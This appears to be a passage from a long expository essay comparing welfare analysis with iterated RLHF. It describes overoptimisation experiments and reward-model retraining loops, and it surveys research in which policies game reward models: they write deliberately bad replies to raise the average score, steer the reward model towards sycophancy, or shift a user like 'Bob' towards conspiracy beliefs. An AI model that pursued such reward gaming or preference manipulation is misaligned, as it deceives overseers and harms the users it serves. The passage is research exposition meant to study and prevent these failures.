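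Because collecting new comparisons is slow and expensive, Ackermann and colleagues reweight the old ones. If the new policy is three times as likely as the old one to write each of the two replies in a comparison, that comparison gets nine times the weight. They prove that, with enough data, this makes the reward model as accurate on the new policy's replies as its functional form allows.

However, the amount of data needed grows with the largest weight, which can be very large. If the new policy is 5% more likely to choose each word of a 100-word reply, it is about 130 times as likely to write the whole reply, and a comparison of two such replies gets a weight of about 17,000. A few comparisons can then largely determine the fitted reward model. Ackermann and colleagues also note that a corrected reward model doesn't guarantee the best policy, and they retrain it only after many updates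 because retraining after each one would take too much computation.

The reference r in V(s | r) consists here of the replies that people compared and the people who compared them. Iterated RLHF updates both. Reweighting updates only the replies, so it keeps the judgements that people made before the new policy existed. Keeping them is a drawback if people have since learned something, but an advantage if the policy has since influenced them.

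### The policy's effect on its next reward model

A reward model can score the current output correctly and still favour changes that make it worse. Suppose the reward model for the one-number loop is restricted to a line through zero, so it scores output y at wy. Retraining sets w to 6 − y for the current y, so the current output's score equals its true quality. Developers usually penalise a policy for moving far from where it started, and here the penalty is 0.25y².

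Ordinary training treats w as fixed and raises y as long as w is greater than 0.5y. If the policy and the reward model adjust gradually, the loop settles at y = 4, where w is 2. The score of 8 is correct there, but the line implies that more detail would raise quality at a rate of 2, when it would lower quality at that rate.

What ordinary training ignores is that raising y by one unit lowers w by one at the next retraining, which reduces the score by y. The complete slope therefore has two terms:

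- standard term: (6 − y) − 0.5y
- effect on the next reward model: −y

Their sum is 6 − 2.5y, which is zero at y = 2.4. This output also maximises true quality minus the penalty.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, derive this split for policies and reward models in general. Let θ be the policy's settings, and φ*(θ) the settings that the reward model reaches after full training on that policy's replies. Let J be the policy's average score minus the penalty, and L the reward model's training error. Then:

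total gradient = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) × (dφ*/dθ)

where dφ*/dθ = −(∂²L/∂φ²)⁻¹ × ∂²L/∂φ∂θ

The derivation assumes that the possible replies form a bounded set, that all the functions are smooth, and that L curves upwards everywhere with a single lowest point. The last assumption is restrictive, and it failed at every checkpoint where Gauthier and colleagues tested it in a small neural network.

Gauthier and colleagues call the second term the steering term, and it also has a form that applies to individual replies. A reply's effective reward is its present score plus the effect that training the reward model on it would have on the average score of all the policy's replies. Ordinary iterated RLHF uses only the present score. Gauthier and colleagues argue that the policy therefore exploits one error in the reward model after another, a failure they call alignment collapse. They say a policy that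 also accounted for the steering term would be "naturally self-correcting", because it would avoid replies that the reward model currently overrates.

Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, adds an estimate of the missing term to training. The exact term requires inverting a matrix too large for a modern language model, so they use a simpler quantity:

−(reward model's score − true quality) × (sensitivity of that score to the model's settings)²

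This lowers the reward of overrated replies and raises that of underrated ones. But it requires knowing the true quality of each reply, and developers train a reward model because they can't measure that for every reply. A second version estimates the unknown error from the change in scores between the last two reward models. Both versions did better than ordinary training in small experiments, and the one with access to true quality did best.

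### When anticipation becomes steering

A policy that accounts for retraining still maximises the reward model's score, not true quality. Its objective matches the developers' only if the retrained model scores its replies accurately on average.

The claim of self-correction holds exactly in at least one case. Suppose raters give each reply an accurate numerical score, and the reward model minimises squared error on the same replies it will score. If the model includes a freely adjustable constant, its errors on those replies average zero. The policy's average score then equals its average true quality, so raising one raises the other, even if the reward model has the wrong functional form.

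RLHF normally uses comparisons, which don't determine the general level of scores. Suppose a reward model scores each reply at w times its length, and raters compare every reply with a standard reply of length 1. The policy writes replies of length 2, which raters prefer 73% of the time, so w is 1 and the average score is 2. The policy then replaces one reply in ten with an empty one, which raters never prefer. The reward model had given empty replies a 27% chance of winning, so it overrated them. Retraining corrects this by raising w to about 1.14. The empty replies score 0, but the average over all replies rises to 0.9 × 2 × 1.14, or about 2.05.

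The policy raised its score by writing deliberately bad replies that the reward model overrated, even though the raters made no mistakes. In this example, subtracting the standard reply's score removes the gain, because the policy's average lead over the standard reply falls from 1 to 0.91.

A delay between fitting the reward model and scoring outputs gives the policy another way to get a score it doesn't deserve. In the original one-number loop, suppose outputs must lie between 0 and 6, and the policy maximises its total score over two rounds, both scored by the reward model fitted to its first output. Producing 3 twice scores 9 + 9 = 18, all of it deserved. Producing 0 and then 6 scores 0 + 36 = 36, although both outputs are worthless. An objective that spans several rounds can encourage this strategy, but ordinary iterated RLHF does not, because each round's training counts only that round's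 scores.

Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge something similar when they describe sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, as optimal for a policy that can steer its reward model towards overrating sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that foresight corrects itself. Their simpler formula happens to avoid some of the difficulty because it considers only how training on a reply changes that reply's own score, so an overrated reply gets no bonus for raising the scores of others. The empty replies, which score 0 whatever w is, would get neither a bonus nor a penalty. In this respect the formula is safer than the objective it approximates. The version without access to true quality has a different weakness. If raters come to enjoy flattery, flattery's score rises from one reward model to the next, and the correction adds a further bonus.

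*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a general condition for when an agent can gain by steering what it learns. In the paper's example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Success as a banker is worth 10 points and success as a doctor is worth 1. The child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor. Asking the mother takes away 1 point whichever career the child adopts, and it teaches the child nothing. The child asks her anyway, because this gives a total of 9 points, while asking the father would give 1.

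Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change the reward function it expects to learn. They call it uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the world, which the agent's actions can reveal but not change. For example, if an agent learns its reward function by asking one of two parents, and the parents always agree, asking either one reveals what both think.

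Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. For example, an agent told to pursue whatever goal people write down in an hour's time could write the goal itself. If it must instead pursue the goal they would have written had nobody switched it on, it gains nothing by tampering with what they write. The drawback is that developers must settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can amend while it runs is almost certainly riggable, and iterated RLHF is attractive mainly because it lets people amend the reward model.

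### People whose preferences the AI can change

An agent that has no influence on the reward model's training can still influence the people whose preferences it serves. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard mathematical model of sequential decisions so that a person's reward function can change, partly in response to the AI's actions.

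Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. At present he would want the system never to show him any, even if he later became a believer. If he did become one, he would want the system always to show them to him. No way of choosing actions is best under both of Bob's reward functions, and Carroll and colleagues call such a situation normatively ambiguous.

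The system's behavior depends on which version of Bob's preferences it uses to score outcomes. Suppose it adds up his satisfaction at each moment, as recommendation systems trained on clicks do. The first conspiracy video loses 100 points, but each later one earns 100 because Bob has become a believer, so converting him raises the total if the system plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person who has two possible reward functions and cannot change back. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change, a system with a long enough horizon will cause the change.

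Shortening a system's planning horizon does not solve the problem. Clickbait gets an immediate click but erodes trust later, so a system that optimizes only for the next step will always choose it, while one with a longer horizon may not.

A system could instead serve Bob's initial preferences, as it would if developers fitted a reward model once and then trained against it. This protects him if he starts as a sceptic. If he starts as a believer, the system keeps him one, and draws him back if he begins to doubt. Retraining the reward model periodically need not help, because Bob will still be a believer and his new feedback will favour the same behaviour. Serving someone's initial preferences can even lead them to abandon those preferences. An AI might encourage a man who wants to be a poet, and keep encouraging him after he has found that he hates the life.

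Another option is to serve the preferences a person ends up with. RLHF for language models resembles this, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have changed their minds by informing or flattering them.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits influence that seems wrong or forbids nearly everything. The most cautious objective accepts a policy only if it scores at least as high as the AI doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. For Bob, only doing nothing qualifies. The city that required approval under both earlier and later tastes had the same problem and kept its existing transport.

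We cannot tell from the mathematics which kinds of influence are wrong. Carroll and colleagues keep the numbers in Bob's example and change the story, and in some versions the influence seems desirable. The same table of rewards could describe a student who dreads opera and comes to love it.

### The parallel with welfare measures

The table separates three situations: prices that depend on the law, as in the valley; reward models whose raters keep the same standard; and reward models whose raters change because of the AI.

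| | Prices that follow the law | Raters' standard stays fixed | AI changes the raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a new reference changes | The standard | The estimate of the standard | Both |
| If two references give opposite rankings | Neither need be mistaken | At least one is mistaken | Either is possible |
| What self-endorsement shows | The law wins at the prices it produces | Raters prefer the output to similar ones, if the model fits well there | The policy may have produced the taste that favors it |
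| What updating does | Replaces one standard with another | Usually reduces error | Reduces error and follows the new taste |

When raters keep the same standard, the resemblance to the valley is mostly superficial. Neither grain price in the valley was an error, but the lines fitted at outputs 0 and 6 were both wrong about distant outputs. A more flexible reward model or gentler training would have exposed the mistake. Retraining is then a form of measurement, and "circular" is too strong a word for it.

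This advantage comes from having a fixed target, which some welfare measures also have. If a rule is meant to reduce deaths from smoke, later evidence can correct a wrong estimate of those deaths, whichever rule is in force. Some AI training uses a target more fixed than raters' opinions, such as whether a computer accepts a mathematical proof, which does not depend on users' tastes.

Even when nobody's standard changes, reward models share another problem with willingness to pay, which is how they weight people. In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) express welfare as a weighted average of the benefits people receive under a policy, with weights that a planner must choose. The weights in a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons depend instead on who made the comparisons and how often, much as the weights in willingness to pay depend on the existing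 distribution of wealth. Rosenfeld and Xu add that research on performative prediction has mostly pursued accuracy, and that alignment research has not explicitly included welfare in its designs. Proving that a loop converges to a stable model therefore reveals little about how well off it leaves people.

Once the AI changes its raters, there is no longer a fixed target, and the case becomes more like the valley. In the last version of the one-number loop, retraining moved the raters' ideal from 3 to 1.5, and the final reward model matched the new ideal perfectly. It was more accurate than its predecessor, but that is irrelevant because each model was accurate about the raters of its own time.

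Developers could try to tell correction from drift by showing the same replies to people who have used the current policy and people who have not. If the two groups agree, and the new reward model predicts their choices better than the old one, retraining has corrected an error. In the example, the users would name 1.5 as their ideal and the non-users would name 3. This difference would show that the standard had changed, but not which group to follow, since the users might have been misled or might have learned something. The comparison also becomes harder as more people use AI, because people who have never used it become rare and probably differ from users in other ways.

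## Experiments and field studies of how people's valuations follow the rules

To tell whether a rule has changed people's standards of value or only corrected their estimates, researchers need to compare people who know the same facts but live under different rules. They can do this for ownership in classroom experiments with coffee mugs. For tastes, they usually have to rely on political events that happened to put people under different rules. Hardly anyone has tried to make the comparison for market prices.

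### Who owns the mug

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, gave a mug to every second student in a Cornell class of 44. The mugs sold for $6 in the campus bookstore, and everyone could examine one. Owners marked which prices on a list they would accept, and the other students marked which they would pay. Trades took place at the price where supply met demand. The experimenters held four such markets and picked one at random to carry out with real money.

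Mugs were assigned by seat, so owners and non-owners should have liked them about equally, and about 11 of the 22 mugs should have been sold. The four markets produced 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades. The median owner asked $5.25 in all four markets, while the median buyer offered $2.75 in the first and $2.25 in the others.

Just before this, the same students had traded tokens that the experimenters would redeem for cash. Over three markets they made 33 trades, exactly as many as theory predicted. So the students seem to have understood the procedure, and neither the effort of trading nor a habit of haggling kept them from trading.

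A difference in wealth explained the whole gap between offers and demands in the clean-air dispute, but being richer by one mug cannot explain the gap between mug owners and buyers. In a further experiment with 77 students, Kahneman and colleagues added a group of "choosers", who had no mug but could take home either one or a sum of money. Owners faced the same two outcomes, yet the median owner valued the mug at $7.12, compared with $3.12 for the median chooser and $2.87 for the median buyer. The extra value that people put on what they already own is known as the endowment effect. In those few minutes, nobody learned anything new about mugs or had time to grow used to one. If the effect is genuine, assigning a right changes the standard used to value it.

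Kahneman and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Knetsch offered three classes the same two goods, a mug and a bar of Swiss chocolate.

| What the class had at the start | Share who ended up choosing the mug |
|---|---|
| A mug each | 89% |
| Neither, with a free choice | 56% |
| A chocolate bar each | 10% |

If the classes given a gift had voted on swapping it for the other good, each would have refused by about nine to one. The experimenter's choice of gift created this lock-in. The class that started with neither good was almost evenly split, which suggests that lock-in could be remedied by taking valuations from people who do not yet hold the right either way. Such people are hard to find once a law is in force.

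The effect also undermines Posner's instruction to give a right to whoever would end up with it if there were no transaction costs. Kahneman and colleagues paired off 70 students and let each pair bargain for as long as they liked. When one student held a ticket worth $3 to its owner and $5 to the partner, 29 of the 35 pairs made a deal. When one held a chocolate bar, only 7 pairs did, although the partner should have valued the bar more in about 17 or 18 pairs. The bar mostly stayed with its first owner even though transaction costs were close to zero, so a judge who asks who would end up with a right may only learn who had it first.

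### Whether training removes the gap

In 2005 the economist Charles Plott and the legal scholar Kathryn Zeiler argued that the gap between owners' asking prices and buyers' offers came from confusion about how experimenters elicit prices. They gave participants anonymity, training and paid practice, and found no gap for mugs. If owners ask for more only because they misunderstand the task, the gap is not evidence about their preferences, and assigning a right need not change the standard used to judge rules.

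The gap persisted in the practice rounds, which used lotteries. In *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions*, Isoni, Loomes and Sugden reported new data that again showed no gap for mugs but a lasting one for lotteries. Plott and Zeiler (2010) replied in *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory* that participants had received no training before the lottery rounds and that many of the lottery valuations were irrational. They added that they had never claimed to remove every gap, only to show that procedures can turn the mug gap "on and off".

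Later attempts to reproduce the mug result had mixed success. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, could not reproduce it, and the gap persisted. Other experiments published that year reproduced it both with and without anonymity, which suggests that practice is the part of the procedure that matters.

Even if practice does remove the gap, this is of limited help to a policy analyst, because a family that learns a factory next door may start emitting fumes has had no practice rounds. Horowitz and McConnell (1999), in *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies*, make the same point about environmental and public decisions generally.

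The gap also appears outside student samples. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, asked representative samples totalling 4,000 American adults both to buy and to sell lottery tickets for real money. In every subgroup, people asked more to sell than they offered to buy. A person's selling price was almost no help in predicting the same person's buying price. If this result carries over from lottery tickets to legal rights, reassigning a right changes not only how much people appear to value it but also which people appear to value it most, which wouldn't happen if ownership simply doubled everyone's valuation.

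Economists usually explain the endowment effect by loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Chapman and colleagues found little sign that people who were more averse to losses in gambles had a larger gap between their selling and buying prices. One theory that fits their data better is that people are cautious. Someone unsure whether a ticket is worth $3 or $6 will not sell it for less than $6 or pay more than $3 for it. This resembles a proposal for handling changing tastes, which treats a person as having one vague preference that covers a range. On that view, ownership changes which end of the range the person reports but not the preference itself, and the circularity arises because the analyst demands a single number.

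### Where the gap is widest

Horowitz and McConnell gathered 45 studies with about 200 usable experiments, on goods ranging from pens to nuclear waste sites. They divided the average amount people demanded by the average amount people offered. The last column of the table applies their ratios to an invented dispute between residents, who would together pay $100 million for something, and a firm, whose profit from the alternative is the same whoever holds the right. It shows the range of profits for which the outcome depends on who holds the right at the start.

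| Type of good | Average ratio | Profits for which the starting point decides |
|---|---|---|
| Public and non-market goods | 10.4 | $100 million to $1,040 million |
| Health and safety | 10.1 | $100 million to $1,010 million |
| Ordinary private goods | 2.9 | $100 million to $290 million |
| Lotteries | 2.1 | $100 million to $210 million |
| Earlier or later receipt of money or goods | 1.95 | $100 million to $195 million |

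The gap is widest for clean air, safety and wildlife, which most often lack a market price, so analysts have to ask people directly how much they value them. A few extreme experiments pull these averages up, and the mean ratio over the whole collection was 7.2 while the median was only 2.6. Studies available by 2012 gave a lower overall average of about 3.3, with 6.2 for environmental goods. The figure for health care is somewhat under 2.

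Poor experimental design does not seem to cause the high ratios. Horowitz and McConnell found that ratios were about as high in experiments with real money as in hypothetical ones, and higher when the method gave people a reason to answer truthfully. Students had lower ratios than the general public.

The gap also persists when little is at stake, whereas a gap caused only by wealth would vanish. The mug experiments found a gap for a $6 object, and Horowitz and McConnell found higher ratios of willingness to accept to willingness to pay for cheaper things.

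### Stockholm's congestion charge

The best evidence on tastes comes from places where governments imposed a rule before most people wanted it. In January 2006 Stockholm began a trial charge on cars crossing the boundary of its inner city. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* recounts how the small Green party made the trial a condition of supporting a Social Democratic national government, although the city's Social Democratic mayor had promised not to introduce charges. The quarrel made the public more hostile to charges.

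The trial ended in July. In a referendum that September, 53% of the city's voters backed the charge, which returned permanently in August 2007. In a poll that year, 66% supported it, according to Corporate Knights' *Toward car free cities*.

Estimates of how much support rose depend on which pre-trial figure is used. In TransportXtra's *Introducing road user charging need not be political suicide*, the scheme's architect, Jonas Eliasson, recalls that just before the trial only 34% expected to vote for a permanent charge. The Harvard Graduate School of Design (2020) puts support at that time at 43%. The rise by the referendum was therefore 19 or 10 percentage points, respectively. ACCESS Magazine (2016) reports that support in the region had fallen significantly between 2004 and 2005, so some of the rise may have been a recovery from a low point during the political fight.

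Learning explains much of this. Traffic across the boundary fell by 22%, and Eliasson thinks people soon saw the benefits and found the charge less bad than they had feared. In *The development of public attitudes towards the Stockholm congestion trial*, Winslott Hiselius, Brundell-Freij and colleagues (2009) report that almost half the respondents to a county-wide survey said they had changed their attitude during the trial, mostly in its favor. Over the same period, the share of newspaper articles that were positive rose, mainly at the expense of neutral ones, while the share of negative articles hardly changed.

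Resignation explains less, because the charge had been off for seven weeks by the time of the referendum and traffic had nearly returned to its old level. People who put up with whatever rule is in force would have voted to keep the charge off, but the majority voted to bring it back.

Self-interest may have added to support later on. Cars running on alternative fuels were exempt from the charge until the end of 2008, and *The Stockholm congestion charges* shows that the exemption substantially raised their sales. Their buyers had less reason to oppose the charge. The paper attributes the strong public support to effects on traffic and to people's general environmental and political attitudes, which they may well have held before the trial.

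This evidence doesn't show that Stockholmers came to like driving less. To test that, researchers would have to ask equally well-informed people, before and after the charge, what they would give up for the same car journey. For now, Stockholm is mainly an example of a corrected estimate. Opposition also weakened in Oslo, Bergen and Trondheim after road tolls began, but only Bergen ended up with a majority in favor.

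### East and West Germany after reunification

Germany offers better evidence of changed tastes, because attitudes there persisted after the rule was gone. In *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) used a large household survey that asked Germans in 1997 and 2002 whether the state or private individuals should provide financial security for people such as the unemployed, the sick and the old. East Germans favored the state more than West Germans did. The difference was greater among older people, who had lived under communism for longer, and it narrowed between the two surveys. They calculated that the difference would take 20 to 40 years to disappear.

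East Germans were poorer and had more to gain from public support, but the difference remained after Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln controlled for income and similar circumstances. Resignation cannot explain loyalty to a system that had collapsed years earlier. Learning is harder to rule out, because East Germans were also more likely to think that social conditions determine how people fare in life. That is a belief about facts, and a West German who shared it might want just as large a role for the state without any difference in taste. East Germans could have learned this from living in a planned economy or from the mass unemployment that followed reunification.

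Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, object that the two regions differed to begin with. The East had a larger working class before the war, and millions of people moved west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, so we can't safely attribute the whole difference to communism. These facts do less to explain why the difference shrank after 1990, when both regions lived under the same laws.

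If tastes take decades to adapt, valuing each year by the tastes of the time can lead to a different decision. In the example of the city's transport network, which lasted 30 years, this method favored rebuilding because tastes adjusted within five years. If they took 20 years, residents would lose $300 a year for 20 years and gain $300 a year for 10, a net loss of $3,000, so the city would keep its existing network. Rebuilding would break even if tastes took 15 years to adjust. Attitudes to the state may well change more slowly than a liking for trains, but an analyst who uses later tastes needs an estimate of how fast they change, and estimates as good as the German one are rare.

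### How far legal rules move prices

There is little evidence on Posner's claim that even a new accident law would change prices too little to matter. Economists often estimate how a law affects the price of the thing it regulates, but seldom how it changes relative prices across the economy. No good estimate seems to exist for Posner's own example, the switch from negligence to strict liability.

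Minimum-wage laws are among the few rules whose effects on prices have been studied many times. Lemos (2008), in *A Survey of the Effects of the Minimum Wage on Prices*, concluded that a 10% rise in the American minimum wage raises food prices by no more than 4% and overall prices by no more than 0.4%. In the two-good example of transport and food, if relative prices changed by 4%, using the old prices would overstate the value of an equally good bundle by about 0.02%. Posner was right about this kind of rule, whose effect on prices would matter only when the options were nearly tied.

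*Why Is Manhattan So Expensive?* (Glaeser, Gyourko and Saks, 2005) compared the price of apartments in Manhattan with the cost of adding another floor to a new building. Prices were more than twice that cost, and the paper attributed the difference to restrictions on land use.

If repealing such restrictions halved the price of housing, and a household always spent a third of its budget on housing, the old prices would overstate the value of an equally good bundle by about 6%, some 300 times the figure for the minimum wage. The repeal would also move a great deal of wealth from owners to tenants and future buyers, which would change whose willingness to pay counts for most. The price channel matters when a rule changes the price of something that takes up much of people's budgets, as land-use law does wherever it makes housing scarce. A law that multiplied the price of shoelaces would hardly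 affect the total, because people spend so little on them.

### What official guidance tells analysts to do

Governments that require cost-benefit analysis have to pick a reference rule. In the United States, the White House budget office did so in Circular A-4, issued in 2003, which requires agencies to compare each option with a baseline, their best assessment of how the world would look without the proposed action. The reference rule is therefore the present rules projected forward, and it stays fixed within any single analysis. But once an agency adopts a rule, that rule becomes part of the next baseline, so a series of analyses can still be circular.

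The 2003 circular treats willingness to pay as the usual measure, on the ground that it is easier to estimate, and allows willingness to accept as a valid alternative. It describes the two as comparable when the change is small and reasonably close substitutes exist. The original mug experiments met both conditions, since mugs are small and the bookstore sold more of them, yet owners asked twice what buyers offered. Clean air and safety often have no close substitute, so many of the rules the circular governs do not meet its conditions for treating the two measures as comparable.

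One advantage of using willingness to pay throughout is that an agency reaches the same answer whichever law is in force, as in the clean-air dispute. But the agency also treats residents as buyers of clean air even after the law has given it to them.

A November 2023 revision of the circular kept the baseline but allowed agencies to give more weight to a dollar that goes to a poorer person. A dollar to someone on half the median income could count about 2.6 times as much as a dollar to someone on the median. This weighting reduces the influence of the existing distribution of wealth on willingness to pay, but it does not correct for the endowment effect. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 text.

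The British Treasury's Green Book uses a similar baseline, called business as usual, and accepts both willingness to pay and willingness to accept. It too permits weighting by income, with a weight of about 2.5 for someone on half the median. Treasury guidance from 2021 also lets analysts use changes in life satisfaction, which don't depend on what people would pay or accept for the thing at issue. It values a one-point rise in one person's life satisfaction for one year, on a scale from 0 to 10, at about £13,000 in 2019 prices. A noise limit that raised the life satisfaction of 1,000 people by a tenth of a point for a year would count as a benefit of about £1.3 million, whether or not those people already had a right to quiet.

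## Experiments that close the loop between reward model and policy

Researchers can train the same language model many times and change one thing in each run, but they can't rerun Stockholm's trial with the same residents and a different law. With a language model, they can also decide in advance what counts as true quality and check every policy against it.

### A large model in place of people

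Experiments on overoptimisation need more comparisons than most researchers can afford to buy from people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the reply with the higher gold score as better. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised a policy against each one. Because the experiment defines true quality as the gold score, they could see when a smaller model's score stopped tracking it.

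The gold score typically rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall to replies unlike those in the training data. If longer replies were always better in that data, the small model learns to reward length and keeps doing so after extra words stop helping. The straight-line reward model in the one-number loop failed in the same way.

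They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n replies and the researcher keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the policy itself. The gold score depends on how far the optimised policy has moved from the original, which researchers usually measure by the KL divergence. To calculate it, they take replies from the new policy, work out how many times likelier the new policy is to write each one than the old policy was, and average the logarithms. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, then:

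- best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the gain from optimising and β the damage from over-optimising. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after testing n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

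The damage term β shrank smoothly as the reward models grew. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, so larger policies did not overoptimise sooner. Penalising movement away from the starting policy did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping early, though this result may depend on the training settings.

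*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model. The study used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The best gold score that best-of-n could reach rose slowly, roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of that number. If the gain were exactly proportional to this quantity, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. For the smallest reward model, the plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain. The pattern held when noise reversed a third of the labels. The experiment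 did not close the loop, because Aouad and colleagues never collected comparisons from an optimised policy.

### Four rounds of retraining

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict what iterated RLHF would achieve. They assumed that α and β stay the same from round to round, and that the distances covered in successive rounds add up. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, then:

gold score = k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

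With k rounds, the peak is k times as high and k times as far from the start as with a single round. Forty rounds would therefore multiply the best possible gain by forty, so the formula must fail at some point, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

Wolf and colleagues ran the loop for four rounds. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their reward models had 70 or 160 million, and their gold model had 7 billion. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of replies to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model compared the replies in each pair. Wolf and colleagues varied what each round inherited from earlier ones, and repeated most arrangements with eight random seeds.

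| What a round can inherit | Options | What worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | The latest 1,000; 1,000 sampled from all rounds; all of them pooled | Pooling |
| Reward models | The latest; the average or the lowest of all their scores; a model with averaged parameters | Little difference at 70 million parameters |
| Policy | The latest; a blend of the latest policy and its own starting point; the original policy | Resetting to the original |

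In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. With pooled comparisons and the policy reset to the original each time, the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed every round. The gains levelled off after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four.

Averages can hide errors among the highest-scoring replies, which influence training most, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of scores from the two models. In every round, the distributions converged at first, then diverged again as the policy moved further away. Retraining delayed and reduced the mismatch, but each new reward model still had a limited range.

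Pooling seems to have helped mainly by providing more comparisons. A sample of 1,000 drawn from all the rounds did only slightly better than the latest 1,000, although it covered the same variety of replies as the full pool. By the fourth round the pool held 4,000. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance, and if a similar threshold applied here, only the pooled arrangement crossed it. Returns diminish quickly beyond that threshold. The rule that Aouad and colleagues found implies that going from 3,000 comparisons to 4,000 would raise the best possible gain by less than 2%. The levelling-off after round three may therefore have happened because each round added relatively little to a larger pool, so it is weak evidence that the loop had settled.

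At the smaller size, combining old reward models was a poor substitute for pooling. With 160 million parameters, however, using either the average or the lowest of their scores came close to pooling by the fourth round. Using the lowest score is more cautious, since a reply must then score well under every past reward model. This resembles the city's rule of making only changes that residents approve of under both their earlier and later tastes, except that the reward models disagree because of errors rather than differences of taste.

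The policy that carried over from round to round did worst. It overoptimised in the first two rounds, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth, even though it had a new reward model each time. After prolonged training, its replies varied too little for it to find better ones. Blended policies improved steadily on average, but runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

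This failure helps explain why the gains fell short of Gao and colleagues' formula. Distances add up only if each round continues from the last, and that arrangement failed. Reaching the formula's highest peak also requires stopping every round at its best point, but Wolf and colleagues trained for a fixed 6,000 steps and went past it. Someone with the gold score could stop in time, but a developer who had that score would not need a reward model. Resetting the policy is safer because it does not require knowing where the peak is, although no round can then build on what the previous policy learned.

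### A loop that drifts away from the best output

Gauthier and colleagues use a steering term to describe how a policy influences its next reward model. They found a loop between the two that retraining the reward model did not fix. In their main simulation, the policy chooses a point in a ten-dimensional space. True quality is 10 at one point and falls quickly in all directions. The reward model is a neural network with two layers of 32 units, trained on the exact quality of the points it is shown. Each round adds five points to a store of 50 and discards the oldest five, so the reward model trains only on the last ten rounds.

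Ordinary training first moved the policy towards the best point, then away from it, and had not reached it after 4,000 rounds, even though every label was accurate. When Gauthier and colleagues added the version of their correction that uses true quality, the policy settled close to the best point.

They then varied the sizes of the reward model and the store. The table shows their results alongside two of the arrangements Wolf and colleagues tried.

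| Experiment | Reward model | Data kept | Policy each round | Result of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 70 million parameters | Everything | Reset | Overoptimisation shrinks |
| Language model | 70 million parameters | A sample of fixed size | Carried over | Policy does not recover |
| Simulation | Two layers of 32 units | Last 50 points | Carried over | Policy drifts away |
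| Simulation | Two layers of 256 units | Last 50 points | Carried over | Drift mostly disappears |
| Simulation | Two layers of 32 units | Everything | Carried over | Policy approaches the best point |

The two sets of experiments agree much more closely than their headline results suggest. A loop goes wrong when a reward model too simple for its task learns only from recent outputs and the policy is never reset. Keeping all the data, or using a larger reward model, largely fixes the problem. Resetting the policy helped in the language-model experiment, but the last row shows that a loop can work without resets if it keeps all its data. Enlarging the store to the last 500 points, or 100 rounds, did not reliably prevent the drift.

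Keeping outputs from earlier rounds matters because a small reward model can fit the current outputs while being wrong about the rest. A model trained on all of them must also account for the poor outputs of earlier rounds, so the policy cannot return to those outputs and receive too high a reward. A perfect record of every harvest and price would not have protected the valley's council from returning to where it started, because its old prices were a different standard and so gave no evidence about the present one.

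Gauthier and colleagues also tested their correction on a language model, Llama-3.2-1B, over 500 rounds of one request each. For each request, the policy wrote eight replies of at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words), and training favored the one with the highest score, with or without the correction. Only the last layer of the reward model could change, so it had little capacity to adapt. The simulation had drifted most when the reward model's capacity was limited in this way.

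Qwen3.5-9B, another language model, then compared the trained policies' answers to 817 questions that tempt people into common falsehoods.

| Correction added to training | Wins over ordinary training | Losses | Ties | Share of untied comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses true quality | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Estimates the error from successive reward models | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

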